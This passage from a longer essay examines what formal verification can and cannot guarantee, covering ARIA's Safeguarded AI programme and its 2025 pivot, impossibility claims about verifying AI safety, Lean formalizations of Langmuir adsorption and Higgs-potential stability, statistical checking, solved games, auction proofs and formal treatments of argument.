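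ARIA had planned to grant one organisation £18 million for the machine-learning part of this work, but in November 2025 it announced that it had stopped the selection. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won.

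The money went to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs, which ARIA plans to release for free. Ammann gives the same reason for this change as Dalrymple, and adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely in the near future, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple said results come faster. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

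This shift is consistent with the critics' argument, since a firewall is much easier to describe than an economy. But ARIA doesn't say the critics persuaded it, and it says it still believes in the programme's vision. Its list of possible later applications still includes epidemics, climate and clinical trials. Rapid progress in AI fits Omohundro's expectations about automated proof better than Dickson's about timing, but it doesn't show that anyone can now build the world models.

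Ammann's thesis also responds to several of the objections. She agrees that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding ways for people to inspect these, such as software that shows them edge cases and hidden assumptions. She says it is an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in question and not another one, which was Dickson's worry about the synthesizer. She suggests that verification of climate or epidemic models might have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. In 1985, Smith had proposed the same change of wording for all program proofs.

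### Two impossibility results

Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out strong guarantees for AI. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, says that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) describes such a result for a system that has to interpret its own rules. In the simplified version, each ambiguous term has two readings, the rules restrict which readings can go together, and the task is to decide whether any combination satisfies all the rules. Thirty terms allow more than a billion combinations. "NP-complete" means that a proposed combination is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

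This is a result about the worst case. Engineers use SMT solvers on chips and contracts, where the problems are at least as hard, and the solvers often succeed because practical problems tend to have helpful structure. A designer can also choose rules that are easy to check, or write down the intended readings and use the computer only to confirm that they are consistent with one another, which is quick by definition. The work on semantic self-verification also concludes that a system that responds quickly to complex rules can't have checked them completely. A worst-case result doesn't support that, since a particular set of rules may be easy to check.

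Young also argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. That strengthens Smith's point about the refrigerator, but a designer could still prove something narrower, such as a limit on a drug pump's dose. Young proposes enforcing safety limits physically, whatever state the software is in. For example, if the pump's reservoir holds only 30 milligrams, no software error can make it deliver 40 unless someone refills it.

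Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a more general limit. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies. His theorem says that for any sound formal theory T there is some size beyond which T can never prove

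P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose T could prove this statement for some x when n is a million. A program could then go through all the proofs in T until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the x in it. That program needs only a fixed search routine and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. If the routine takes a few thousand bits, x has a complexity of only a few thousand. T would then have proved a false statement, that the complexity of x exceeds a million, which a sound theory can't do.

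The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case of high complexity. The part that T can't prove is K(x) > n, and a safety check doesn't need to prove how complex the string is. Suppose the policy requires the first bit of x, which switches on the brakes, to be 1. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. A verifier can certify every one of them by reading that bit, however complex the rest of the string is.

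Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output. This is a good idea, but it would not get around the limit he claims, because if T could not prove that an output complies, there would be no proof in T to attach.

Some policies do face a limit of this kind. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it eventually stops, so no sound verifier can certify every program that runs forever. But a developer doesn't have to accept every possible program. As Omohundro says, engineers can write theirs so that a proof is available, and a gatekeeper can reject any program without one. The gatekeeper will then also reject some safe proposals, like the 40-milligram dose for the patient who could have taken it.

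## Formalization projects in empirical science

A gatekeeper's model of the world would have to come from science, and scientists have begun to put parts of their own work into proof assistants. How much a machine can check depends on the part. Suppose a chemist claims that a certain charcoal takes up a gas according to a formula that Irving Langmuir published in 1918. The claim breaks down like this:

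| Part | In the example | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | The formula follows from assumptions about the surface | Every step |
| Calculation | A program works out the formula's constant from the readings | That the program meets its specification |
| Statistical inference | The constant lies in a certain range with 95% confidence | That the method gives this confidence if its assumptions hold |
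| Measurement | The gauge read 1 bar when half the surface was full | Arithmetic on the readings, but not their accuracy |
| Hypothesis | This charcoal's surface fits the assumptions | Whether the hypothesis contradicts other written claims |

### Langmuir's formula in Lean

Gas molecules land on a solid surface, stay for a while and leave again. Langmuir's formula gives the share θ of the surface's sites that are full at pressure P:

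θ = KP / (1 + KP)

K measures how strongly the surface holds the gas. When KP = 1, half the sites are full. Tripling the pressure raises the share to three quarters, and no pressure fills the surface completely. The formula depends on three assumptions about the surface:

- The sites are identical, so the same two constants, k₁ for landing and k₂ for leaving, apply to all of them.
- The molecules form one layer, so each site is either empty or holds one molecule.
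- The molecules don't interact, so having neighbours doesn't make a molecule leave sooner or later.

If S sites are empty and A are full, molecules land at the rate k₁PS and leave at the rate k₂A. At equilibrium these rates are equal, so A = KPS, where K = k₁/k₂. The share of full sites is then

A / (S + A) = KPS / (S + KPS) = KP / (1 + KP)

Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, checked this derivation in Lean. They had to add conditions that textbooks leave out, such as that S and k₂ are not zero, because the argument divides by them. An error in their own article shows why such checking is useful. One equation in the manuscript they first submitted had S where the total number of sites belonged. Neither they nor the reviewers noticed, and a reader who found the article online pointed it out. Lean would have rejected the equation,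 but they had used it to check only the code, not the manuscript.

The Lean theorem is about real numbers, and the assumptions about the surface enter it only through equations such as k₁PS = k₂A. It also covers a negative pressure with KP = −2, for which the calculated share of full sites is 200%. Bobbin and colleagues could have excluded such cases by requiring positive values, but a chemist could not determine from any condition on the numbers whether a particular piece of charcoal has identical sites.

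Suppose it doesn't. On half the sites K is 10, and on the other half it is 0.1 (with pressure in bars). Averaging the two halves gives these shares:

| Pressure | Langmuir's formula with K = 1 | The mixed surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bar | 9% | 25% |
| 1 bar | 50% | 50% |
| 10 bars | 91% | 75% |

A chemist who measured only at 1 bar would find perfect agreement with the formula, even though the surface violates its first assumption. The proof is valid whether or not the surface satisfies that assumption. The chemist can detect the violation only by measuring at other pressures.

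### More layers, gas laws and motion

In 1938 Stephen Brunauer, Paul Emmett and Edward Teller dropped the assumption of a single layer and let molecules pile up without limit. Their BET formula gives an infinite volume of gas on the surface at a pressure of 1/C_L, where C_L is a constant from the derivation. They reasoned that this must be the saturation pressure P₀, at which the gas condenses into a liquid. Bobbin and colleagues found that this reasoning holds only if another constant, which compares the first layer with the later ones, is at least 1. Otherwise the formula gives an infinite volume at two different pressures. Lean's library also lacked some of the mathematics of limits they needed, so they added P₀ = 1/C_L as a premise.

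When one of the researchers who formalized BET theory described the proof to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate." The researchers agree that the theory often fails to match experiments, and claim only to have verified its logic.

Bobbin and colleagues also derived Boyle's law, that pressure times volume stays constant, from the ideal gas law for a closed system at constant temperature. They derived the standard equations for motion under constant acceleration too, but had to add a condition that the motion is smooth. Lean assigns a derivative of zero wherever a function has no derivative, so a zero derivative doesn't guarantee that a quantity is constant.

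The Lean formalization of Boyle's law uses a questionable definition of an adiabatic system as one whose energy is constant. The term usually means that no heat flows in or out. Compressing a gas in an insulated cylinder is adiabatic in this usual sense, but it increases the gas's energy. Lean accepts the definition because it is free of contradiction, and the proof of Boyle's law doesn't use it, but anyone who built on it could prove false statements about real cylinders.

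### An error in a theorem about Higgs fields

Physlib, recently renamed from PhysLean, is the largest collection of physics in Lean. Its contributors choose a starting point and work out what follows, as in an ordinary physics article, rather than trying to derive all of physics from a few axioms. Someone may later derive that starting point from something more fundamental.

Joseph Tooby-Smith wanted to add some standard results about the two-Higgs-doublet model. Current theory has one Higgs doublet, a field with two complex components that is involved in giving other particles their mass, and this popular extension adds a second. The fields have a potential energy V, and physicists need to know whether V is stable, meaning that it has a lower bound. One can write it as

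V = r·J₂(k) + r²·J₄(k)

where r is the overall size of the fields and k is a set of three numbers, with k₁² + k₂² + k₃² ≤ 1, that describes how the two fields relate to each other. J₂ and J₄ depend on k and on the model's constants. A widely cited 2006 article by Markos Maniatis and three colleagues claimed that V is stable exactly when, for every k,

J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0

This looks right. If J₄ is positive, the r² term wins in the end, so V can't fall forever as r grows. But that gives a separate lower bound for each k, and stability requires one bound that works for all of them. As Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, reports, the attempt to formalize the argument revealed the gap. He gives a counterexample with

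J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)²

It meets the condition, because J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ must be 0. For any other k with a negative k₂, the lowest value V reaches as r varies is

−k₂² / (4(1 − k₁)²)

With k₁ = 0.8 and k₂ = −0.6 this is −2.25. If k₂ is as negative as the limit on k allows, it is about −25 at k₁ = 0.98 and −250 at k₁ = 0.998. For each k there is a lowest value, but these values have no lower bound, so V is unstable. Tooby-Smith proved this in Lean, along with a correct condition that includes a single constant for all k.

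As far as he knows, this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a physics article. He doesn't expect it to affect many later results, because it concerns only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many authors consider only the r² term anyway. The error worries him because he had chosen an article that seemed easy to formalize and likely to be correct. It was one of the first physics research articles that anyone had tried to formalize, so the sample is far too small to estimate how common such errors are. The proof assumes the form of the potential, and experiments must determine whether nature has a second Higgs doublet.

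### Statistical tests with their assumptions in writing

Statistical tests usually report a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga (2024), in *StatWhy*, present a tool that checks whether a program uses such tests properly. In one example, an analyst wants to show that the average of some population differs from 1.0. The analyst has to write down what the test requires:

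- The data are a sample from a population with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.
- Nobody has run another test before this one.
- The average could be either above or below 1.0.

If one of these is missing, the verification fails and the analyst can see which. The check typically takes about nine seconds.

Nobody can prove the first requirement, because it concerns a whole population and the analyst has seen only a sample. StatWhy is meant to remind analysts to examine it in other ways. If an analyst wrongly declares that people's incomes are normally distributed, StatWhy will accept the program. It also assumes that the functions for calculating the p-values are correct.

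StatWhy is more powerful against p-hacking, the practice of running many tests and reporting only the best result. When there is no real effect, one test has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, but 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of giving at least one. Kawamoto and colleagues show a program that runs two tests and reports the smaller p-value. StatWhy keeps a record of both tests and rejects the claim. It accepts only the bound

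p ≤ p₁ + p₂

so an analyst with p-values of 0.03 and 0.40 may claim at most 0.43. The record covers only the tests in the program, though. Someone who ran 19 others last week can still declare that there were none.

### Why data can't prove a hypothesis

The chemist's hypothesis covers every piece of this charcoal at every pressure, now and in the future, but any set of measurements is finite. This is the problem of induction. The philosopher Carl Hempel (1981) observed that if every A we have seen came with a B, nothing guarantees that the unseen ones will too, yet we stake our lives on some such beliefs. Even if a hypothesis H implies an observation O, O doesn't imply H. For example, the mixed surface agrees with Langmuir's formula at 1 bar but doesn't satisfy its assumptions. A proof assistant would therefore correctly reject the step from the data to the hypothesis.

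Refuting a hypothesis looks easier, since if H implies O and O is false, H must be false. But H almost never implies an observation by itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that scientists test it together with other assumptions:

H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ ⊢ O

Suppose the chemist expects 91% of the sites to be full at 10 bars and measures 75%. The sites may differ from one another, but the gauge may also be faulty, the surface dirty or the gas not yet at equilibrium. A machine can confirm that at least one assumption is false but can't identify which one.

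Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers had to choose between doubting Newton's theory and assuming that an unknown planet existed. When Uranus departed from the orbit the theory predicted, they kept the theory and assumed an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, some astronomers proposed another planet, but nobody found one. The error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's later replaced.

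### Hempel's provisos

Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, argued that the difficulty goes deeper. Take two bar magnets hanging side by side on threads. The theory of magnetism leads us to expect that they will line up, but a strong draught or another magnet nearby could prevent it. The prediction therefore needs a proviso, an assumption that nothing else present affects the result. If T is the theory and S₁ and S₂ describe the situation before and after, then

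P, S₁, T ⊢ S₂

where P is now the proviso. Duhem and Quine had shown that a hypothesis needs help from others to yield a prediction. Hempel's stronger conclusion was that even a complete set of scientific theories usually yields none, because the theories don't rule out disturbances in the case at hand. The same assumption, that nothing else matters, was left over when a designer tried to list everything that could fool the radar at Thule.

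A theory often can't express its own provisos. The theory of magnetism has no terms for draughts. Newton's mechanics does better, because its second law refers to the total force on a body. For two stars that orbit each other, one can write the proviso as

total force on each star = gravitational pull of the other star

Anyone could assume in Lean that only gravity is acting and derive the orbits. But to use the result, an astronomer must still judge that no other force is acting, including kinds that physicists haven't discovered. Hempel also considered making predictions probable rather than certain, but objected that the theory of magnetism, for example, doesn't cover how often a draught might move a magnet.

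His account of a dispute about the electron shows how scientists make this judgement in practice. Robert Millikan measured the electric charges on tiny oil drops and concluded that they were all multiples of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft found smaller charges. Millikan blamed disturbances such as dust, evaporation and weak batteries. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude these and still got his results, but they weren't generally reproducible, and physicists gradually stopped paying attention to them, though nobody ever fully explained them. Millikan had also left some of his own deviant measurements unpublished, sometimes without even guessing at the cause. He was right about the electron, but a checker that enforced StatWhy's rule against selective reporting would have flagged these omissions.

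(Lange (1993) draws a further consequence from Hempel's problem, using the law that metals expand when heated. Read literally, many accepted laws don't describe any regularity, since a heated bar in a strong enough clamp may not get longer.)

### Numerical models of nature

In the early 1990s, US agencies were using computer models to judge whether radioactive waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and some reports described such models as "verified". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) replied in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. They accepted that people can verify a model's purely mathematical parts, because these are closed, meaning that the definitions contain everything that affects the result. Natural systems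 are open, in that geologists measure how easily water passes through rock at a few points and have to estimate the rest, and even the measurements depend on assumptions about the instruments.

Agreement with past data doesn't close the system, because different models can fit the same data. Imagine that groundwater flows steadily through a layer of rock. The slope of the water table is

slope = flow / conductivity

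where conductivity measures how easily water passes through. A flow of 1 with a conductivity of 10 gives a slope of 0.1, and so does a flow of 2 with a conductivity of 20. Both versions match the water levels in every well, but in the second the water moves twice as fast, so leaking waste would reach a village in half the time. Oreskes and colleagues add that two errors can cancel each other without anyone noticing, and that conditions may change after the modellers have fitted their model. They cite a review of five cases in which researchers later compared a groundwater model's predictions with events. None of the five had predicted the future accurately.

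Those comparisons are stronger evidence against the models than the argument from logic, which applies to all knowledge of nature, including astronomers' tables of the moon. Part of the disagreement was about words. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called the validation of models essential while others called it impossible. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) defend verification in a narrower sense, arguing that people can check with high confidence that a program solves its equations correctly, and that the main obstacle is showing that the equations fit reality. Oreskes and colleagues had allowed for much of this when they discussed the closed mathematical parts of models.

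### Proofs about probability and consistency

The best reply to these objections is that scientists rarely need certainty, and that a machine can check a proof about probabilities. StatWhy's bound for two tests is a small example. A more general one is Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a manufacturer picks n charcoal pellets at random from a batch and tests whether each meets a standard. The probability that the share of good pellets in the sample differs from the share in the whole batch by ε or more is at most

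2e^(−2nε²)

For 1,000 pellets and a difference of 5 percentage points, the probability is less than 1.4%, even if the batch contains a billion pellets. This bound is proved, and it covers pellets that nobody has tested. It also avoids Hempel's objection about draughts, because the probability comes from the random choice of pellets, which the manufacturer controls, rather than from a theory of charcoal.

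The bound still depends on choosing the pellets at random. It doesn't apply if a worker takes all 1,000 from the top of the sack and the fragile ones have sunk to the bottom. It also doesn't cover next year's batch, which may come from different wood. The manufacturer has to judge whether the two batches are alike, so the problem of induction remains, though it is much smaller and clearer.

For climate and epidemic models, where nobody can draw a random sample of possible futures, ARIA's programme suggests checking consistency instead of correctness. This can be useful, since Tooby-Smith found the error about Higgs fields by checking whether a conclusion followed from its premises. A simple epidemic model divides N people into those who can still catch a disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered (R):

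S′ = −βSI/N

I′ = βSI/N − γI

R′ = γI

Here β sets how fast the disease spreads and γ how fast people recover. The three rates of change add up to zero, so a machine can prove that the model never creates or loses a person. If a programmer left out the γI in the second line, the proof would fail. But the sum is zero for every value of β, so a model in which the disease spreads twice as fast as it really does would pass the same check.

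## Formal analyses of strategy

An opponent may guess a player's plan and change course, so a proof that a strategy works has to cover every reply the opponent could make. In a board game the rules determine the possible replies, and for a few games computers have checked enough of them to establish the result when neither player makes a mistake.

### Solved games

Researchers call a game "ultra-weakly solved" if they know who wins with perfect play, even if they don't know how. Hex on large boards is an example, since the first player can always win but nobody has found the winning strategy. If researchers also know a strategy that achieves the result from the opening position, the game is weakly solved. A game is strongly solved if they know the result of every position that can arise.

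In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced that they had weakly solved checkers and that perfect play leads to a draw. They worked out the result of every position with one piece on the board, then with two, and so on up to ten, which made a database of 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached the database. This search covered only about 10¹⁴ of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

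A proof can skip most of the possible games because a player needs only one good move at each turn. Imagine a game of four turns with ten possible moves at each, which allows 10,000 games. To show that the first player can't lose, a program has to check one move at each of her two turns and all ten replies at each of her opponent's, or 100 games. Another 100 show that the second player can't lose either, so the game is a draw. A program that plays this way never loses, but it may fail to win when its opponent blunders.

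Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reports that Othello, which has around 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw with perfect play. He used an existing Othello program to estimate the results of nearly three million early positions. He then picked 2,587 that would together prove a draw if their estimates were right, and confirmed every one. This required solving about 1.5 billion later positions, for which the program searched some 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. The estimates only guided the search, so a bad one could waste time but couldn't make the final result wrong.

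Both results rest on very large computations, and neither paper reports a check by a proof assistant. Schaeffer and colleagues had some of their calculations independently verified. They stored only the top of the proof, about ten million positions, because the full proof would have filled many tens of terabytes. The program must recompute the rest for any user who wants to see it. Takizawa concedes that he can't rule out processor or memory faults, but he has published his software so that others can repeat the work. Both papers argue that an isolated error would be very unlikely to change the result. That is reasonable for a random fault, but a programming bug could repeat the same mistake in millions of positions. Mathematicians had similar doubts about the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which a proof assistant has since confirmed.

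Poker is harder to solve because the players can't see each other's cards. A player who bets only on good cards gives them away, so she has to bluff sometimes, at random. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues studied the two-player version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their program played against itself. After each round, it calculated how much better the alternatives at every decision would have done, then chose the better ones more often. This took 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days on 200 computers.

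The team then calculated how much the best possible opponent could gain against the resulting strategy. The answer was 0.000986 big blinds per game on average (the big blind is the unit of stakes). To judge whether this matters, Bowling and colleagues imagined such an opponent playing 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so after a lifetime of play nobody could reliably detect an advantage smaller than

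1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00105

They therefore call the game "essentially weakly solved". They also proved that with perfect play the dealer wins between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per game. Calculating the opponent's best reply is a useful check because it works regardless of how the program found the strategy. But it depends on another large program, which the team tested on small games and did not formally verify.

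### Proofs about rules that people design

People who design the rules can choose ones that are easier to reason about. In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey proved that no bidder can do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to them.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so you can do no better than bid what the item is worth to you. Suppose it is worth 10. If the highest rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins the item for 7, and a lower bid forgoes a profit of 3. If the highest rival bid is 12, you could win only by paying 2 more than the item is worth to you. This argument doesn't depend on what the other bidders know or believe, which is rare in strategy. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2016)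 presents a version checked by the proof assistant Isabelle.

In *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code*, Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2013) used Isabelle to analyse the more complicated Vickrey auction with several items. They proved that every valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome, that no item goes to two bidders and that no payment is negative. They also wanted to generate the auction software from the definitions. Isabelle can't run a textbook definition such as "the allocation with the highest total value", so they wrote a second definition as an algorithm and set out to prove the two equivalent. That proof was unfinished in 2013, but Kerber and colleagues report that the team completed it by 2015. The code that connects the auction to users and databases remains unverified.

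The auction can satisfy every proved property and still earn the seller nothing, as one of the team's own examples shows. Bidder 1 offers 2 for items A and B together, while bidders 2 and 3 each offer 2 for either item alone. The auction gives one item each to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of 4. Each winner pays the highest total value the other bidders could have had without that winner, minus the value the others get now. Without bidder 2, the highest total would be 2, and bidder 3 gets 2 now, so bidder 2 pays nothing. By the same calculation, bidder 3 also pays nothing. The seller gives both items away although bidder 1 offered 2 for them.

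Caminati and colleagues expect proofs to have only a secondary effect on auction design, because the most prominent failures come from the auction's interaction with the surrounding economy. For example, bidders threaten each other or collude. Caminati and colleagues also mention the case of a seller who offers two licences in turn and sets the minimum price of the second at the selling price of the first, as Turkey did with mobile-phone licences in 2000. If a licence is worth 5 billion to a monopolist and 2 billion to each of two competitors, a firm can bid 3 billion for the first. Nobody will then pay 3 billion for the second, so the firm gets a monopoly without breaking any rules.

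### Is honesty the best policy?

Proofs about smart contracts mostly concern what the code does. Brugger, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *CheckMate*, ask whether people have good reason to follow a blockchain protocol honestly. Their tool takes a tree of the players' possible choices, with everyone's gain or loss at the end of each branch, and uses an SMT solver to check two requirements:

- An honest player doesn't lose money, whatever the others do.
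- Nobody gains by departing from honest behaviour, even by colluding.

One of their examples comes from Bitcoin's Lightning Network, on which two people lock up money in a channel, pay each other back and forth, and finally close the channel and divide what is there. Suppose Alice is entitled to 5 coins and tries to claim 3 of Bob's as well. If Bob does nothing, he loses 3. If he proves that she cheated, he receives her 5 and pays a fee of 1, which leaves him 4 better off. Alice can foresee this, so she has no reason to cheat. But if she had only half a coin in the channel, Bob would lose half a coin by exposing her. The protection works only if

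Alice's balance ≥ the fee

CheckMate treats such amounts as symbols, so one proof covers every balance that meets the condition. If a protocol isn't secure, the tool looks for the weakest condition that would make it secure. The simple version of this game has 12 combinations of strategies, and the full version has about 16 trillion. On a protocol that routes payments through intermediaries, CheckMate returned a known attack as a counterexample. In this attack, two intermediaries share a secret and bypass the one between them, who has locked up money for the payment and earns no fee.

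*Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024) reports that an improved version settled 15 examples, five of them based on real protocols. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) objects that tools like this examine protocols in isolation, although people's incentives also depend on other applications and on the underlying blockchain. Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis is only as good as its list of possible interactions. For example, Bob always gets his turn in the simple tree, but in practice he must respond before a deadline. If Alice can keep his computer offline until then, she keeps his 3 coins.

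### A small game and two mistakes

Suppose a company will launch a product in either the north or the south, and its only rival will cut prices in one of the two regions. Neither knows the other's choice. The table gives the company's profit in millions, and we assume the rival loses whatever the company gains.

| | Rival cuts prices in the south | Rival cuts prices in the north |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in the north | 2 | −1 |
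| Launch in the south | −1 | 1 |

If the company always chose the north, a rival who expected this could make it lose 1. It does better to choose at random. If it picks the north with probability p, its average profit is

3p − 1 if the rival cuts prices in the south

1 − 2p if the rival cuts prices in the north

The first rises with p and the second falls, so the company's worst case is best at p = 0.4, where both equal 0.2. The company can guarantee this average even if the rival knows the probability. It can't guarantee more, because a rival who cuts prices in the south with probability 0.4 holds the company's average to 0.2 whatever the company does.

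Suppose the 2 in the table should have been 4, because the northern market is bigger than the company thought. The best probability becomes 2/7 and the guarantee 3/7, or about 0.43. A company that still uses 0.4 is guaranteed only 0.2, less than half of what it could have secured. The opposite error is worse, because if the 2 should have been 1, a company using 0.4 loses 0.2 on average when the rival cuts prices in the south.

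The rival might also have a move that isn't in the table, such as a patent lawsuit that costs the company 3 wherever it launches. The guarantee then falls to −3, and no value of p can raise it.

### Why open-ended strategy resists proof

No rulebook lists the moves in business, diplomacy or war. A company's lawyers may anticipate a lawsuit from a rival but overlook that the rival could also buy the only factory that makes a vital part. Opponents look for whatever the other side has left out, as people attacking a computer system do. A general who knows that the enemy has ruled out an attack through the mountains therefore has a good reason to attack there.

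People also disagree about payoffs. The company's sales department may value the northern market at 4 million and its accountants at 1 million. Ministers in the same government may disagree about whether a small piece of territory is worth a year of bad relations. One side's loss is also usually not the other's gain. A price war may hurt both companies, in which case the rival's best choice depends on its own payoffs, which the company can only guess.

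Beliefs matter too once a plan depends on how the other side will react. Suppose a country threatens to retaliate if its neighbour blockades a port. The blockade gains the neighbour 1 if there is no retaliation and costs it 4 if there is. If the neighbour thinks the probability of retaliation is r, it expects

(1 − r) − 4r = 1 − 5r

so the threat works if r is above 20%. Anyone can prove that, but the country making the threat can't look up r. Bowling and colleagues quote John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, who said that real life involves asking "what is the other man going to think I mean to do".

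Checkers players can't change the rules, but companies lobby for new laws, and governments leave treaties or persuade an opponent's ally to change sides. Any of these actions replaces the analysed game with a different one.

Finally, a guarantee about averages means less for a one-off decision. The poker strategy's tiny flaw would go undetected for 61 million games, but the company launches its product once and gets 2, 1 or −1, never the average of 0.2. If the rival cuts prices in the south, the company has a 60% chance of losing a million even if it follows the best strategy. Its managers then can't easily tell whether they were unlucky or their table was wrong.

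None of these difficulties comes from a lack of computing power, which has been the main obstacle in games with fixed rules. The database of checkers positions with up to eight pieces took seven years to compute, finishing in 1996, and the same team repeated the computation in a month in 2001. Seventeen years before Bowling's team solved its version of poker, two leading researchers wrote that nobody was likely ever to solve a full-scale version. Chess remains far too large to solve, though Takizawa suggests it might be the next big game to be solved. The launch game takes only a few lines of algebra to solve, and a faster computer would produce the same 0.2 from the same incomplete table.

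### Refuting a plan

Even so, a partial analysis can show that a plan fails. One counterexample is enough, and people can check each of its steps against what they know. Kerber and colleagues report that in 2015 the start-up Aesthetic Integration formally described the rules of a "dark pool", a private share-trading venue, run by the bank UBS. The company confirmed a breach that the American regulator had already found. It also discovered, without needing a theory of how traders think, that the venue's ranking of orders was inconsistent. One order could rank above a second, and the second above a third, without the first ranking above the third.

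A proof can rule out a whole class of plans. Suppose a committee wants a voting rule that turns its members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If everyone prefers X to Y, so should the group. The group's ranking of X and Y should depend only on how members rank those two, and no single member should always get their way. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions, and two proof assistants have checked the argument. Even with only two voters and three options, the result rules out all 6³⁶ possible rules.

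An analysis can also find the assumption a plan depends on. In matching theory, which covers problems such as assigning doctors to hospitals, two economists found in 2013 that many results of a well-known article needed an unstated condition. They found this without a computer, but Kerber and colleagues think formalizing the article would probably have exposed the omission.

The launch plan depends on the value of the northern market. If that market is worth x million instead of 2 million, and the company still picks it with probability 0.4, the company's average profit when the rival cuts prices in the south is 0.4x − 0.6 million, which is negative if x is below 1.5. The sales department and the accountants therefore only have to agree on whether the market is worth at least 1.5 million, but they would still have to think of the lawsuit themselves.

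## Formal treatments of persuasion, law and ordinary argument

Before a company launches a product in the north, its sales department has to win over the board. Suppose the department argues like this:

- If the northern market is worth at least 1.5 million, the company should launch there.
- The northern market is worth 2 million.
- So the company should launch there.

A director can ask whether the conclusion follows, whether the premises are true and whether the board will accept the argument. A proof can settle only the first question. The conclusion does follow, and a proof assistant could confirm it. The second premise is false if the accountants are right that the market is worth only 1 million. The board may accept the argument because it likes the head of sales, or reject it because her last forecast was wrong.

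### Demonstration and argumentation

The philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca built a theory on this difference in *The New Rhetoric*, published in French in 1958. They contrasted demonstration with argumentation, a looser kind of argument that aims to win or strengthen an audience's agreement, according to notes from McMaster University. A demonstration, such as a proof in algebra, starts from fixed axioms and is correct whoever reads it. In argumentation, the speaker starts from whatever the audience already accepts. A doctor who wants patients to stop smoking may talk to one about his grandchildren and to another about money. A passage quoted in University of Notre Dame Press' *The New Rhetoric* describes argumentation as "in its entirety, relative to the audience to be influenced".

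Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's theory seems to make any argument good if the crowd likes it, and Scott (2024) reports that many theorists think it is open to this objection. Their answer was the "universal audience", an ideal that might consist of all reasonable people. An argument fit for that audience is better than one that merely sways a crowd. But each speaker has to imagine the universal audience, and its standards aren't fixed, so nobody can write them down for a computer to check arguments against.

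### Gödel's argument for God

Some arguments outside mathematics start from explicit axioms. The logician Kurt Gödel left a manuscript with an argument for God's existence from axioms about "positive" properties. A God-like being has all of these properties, including necessary existence. Dana Scott, another logician, wrote down a slightly different version in the 1970s.

Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo put the argument into a form that theorem provers can process, as they describe in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013). The provers confirmed that Scott's conclusion follows from his axioms, and another tool showed that those axioms don't contradict each other. But in 2013 a prover called LEO-II found a contradiction in Gödel's own version, which people had been discussing for some forty years without noticing it. Benzmüller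 and Woltzenlogel Paleo took a long time to understand the prover's output, and published a readable explanation in 2016. It goes roughly like this:

1. Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily brings all the thing's properties with it. He forgot to require that the thing have the essence itself.
2. Nothing can be a round square, so it is trivially true that every round square is made of iron, or has any other property. Being a round square therefore counts as an essence of everything, including the Eiffel Tower.
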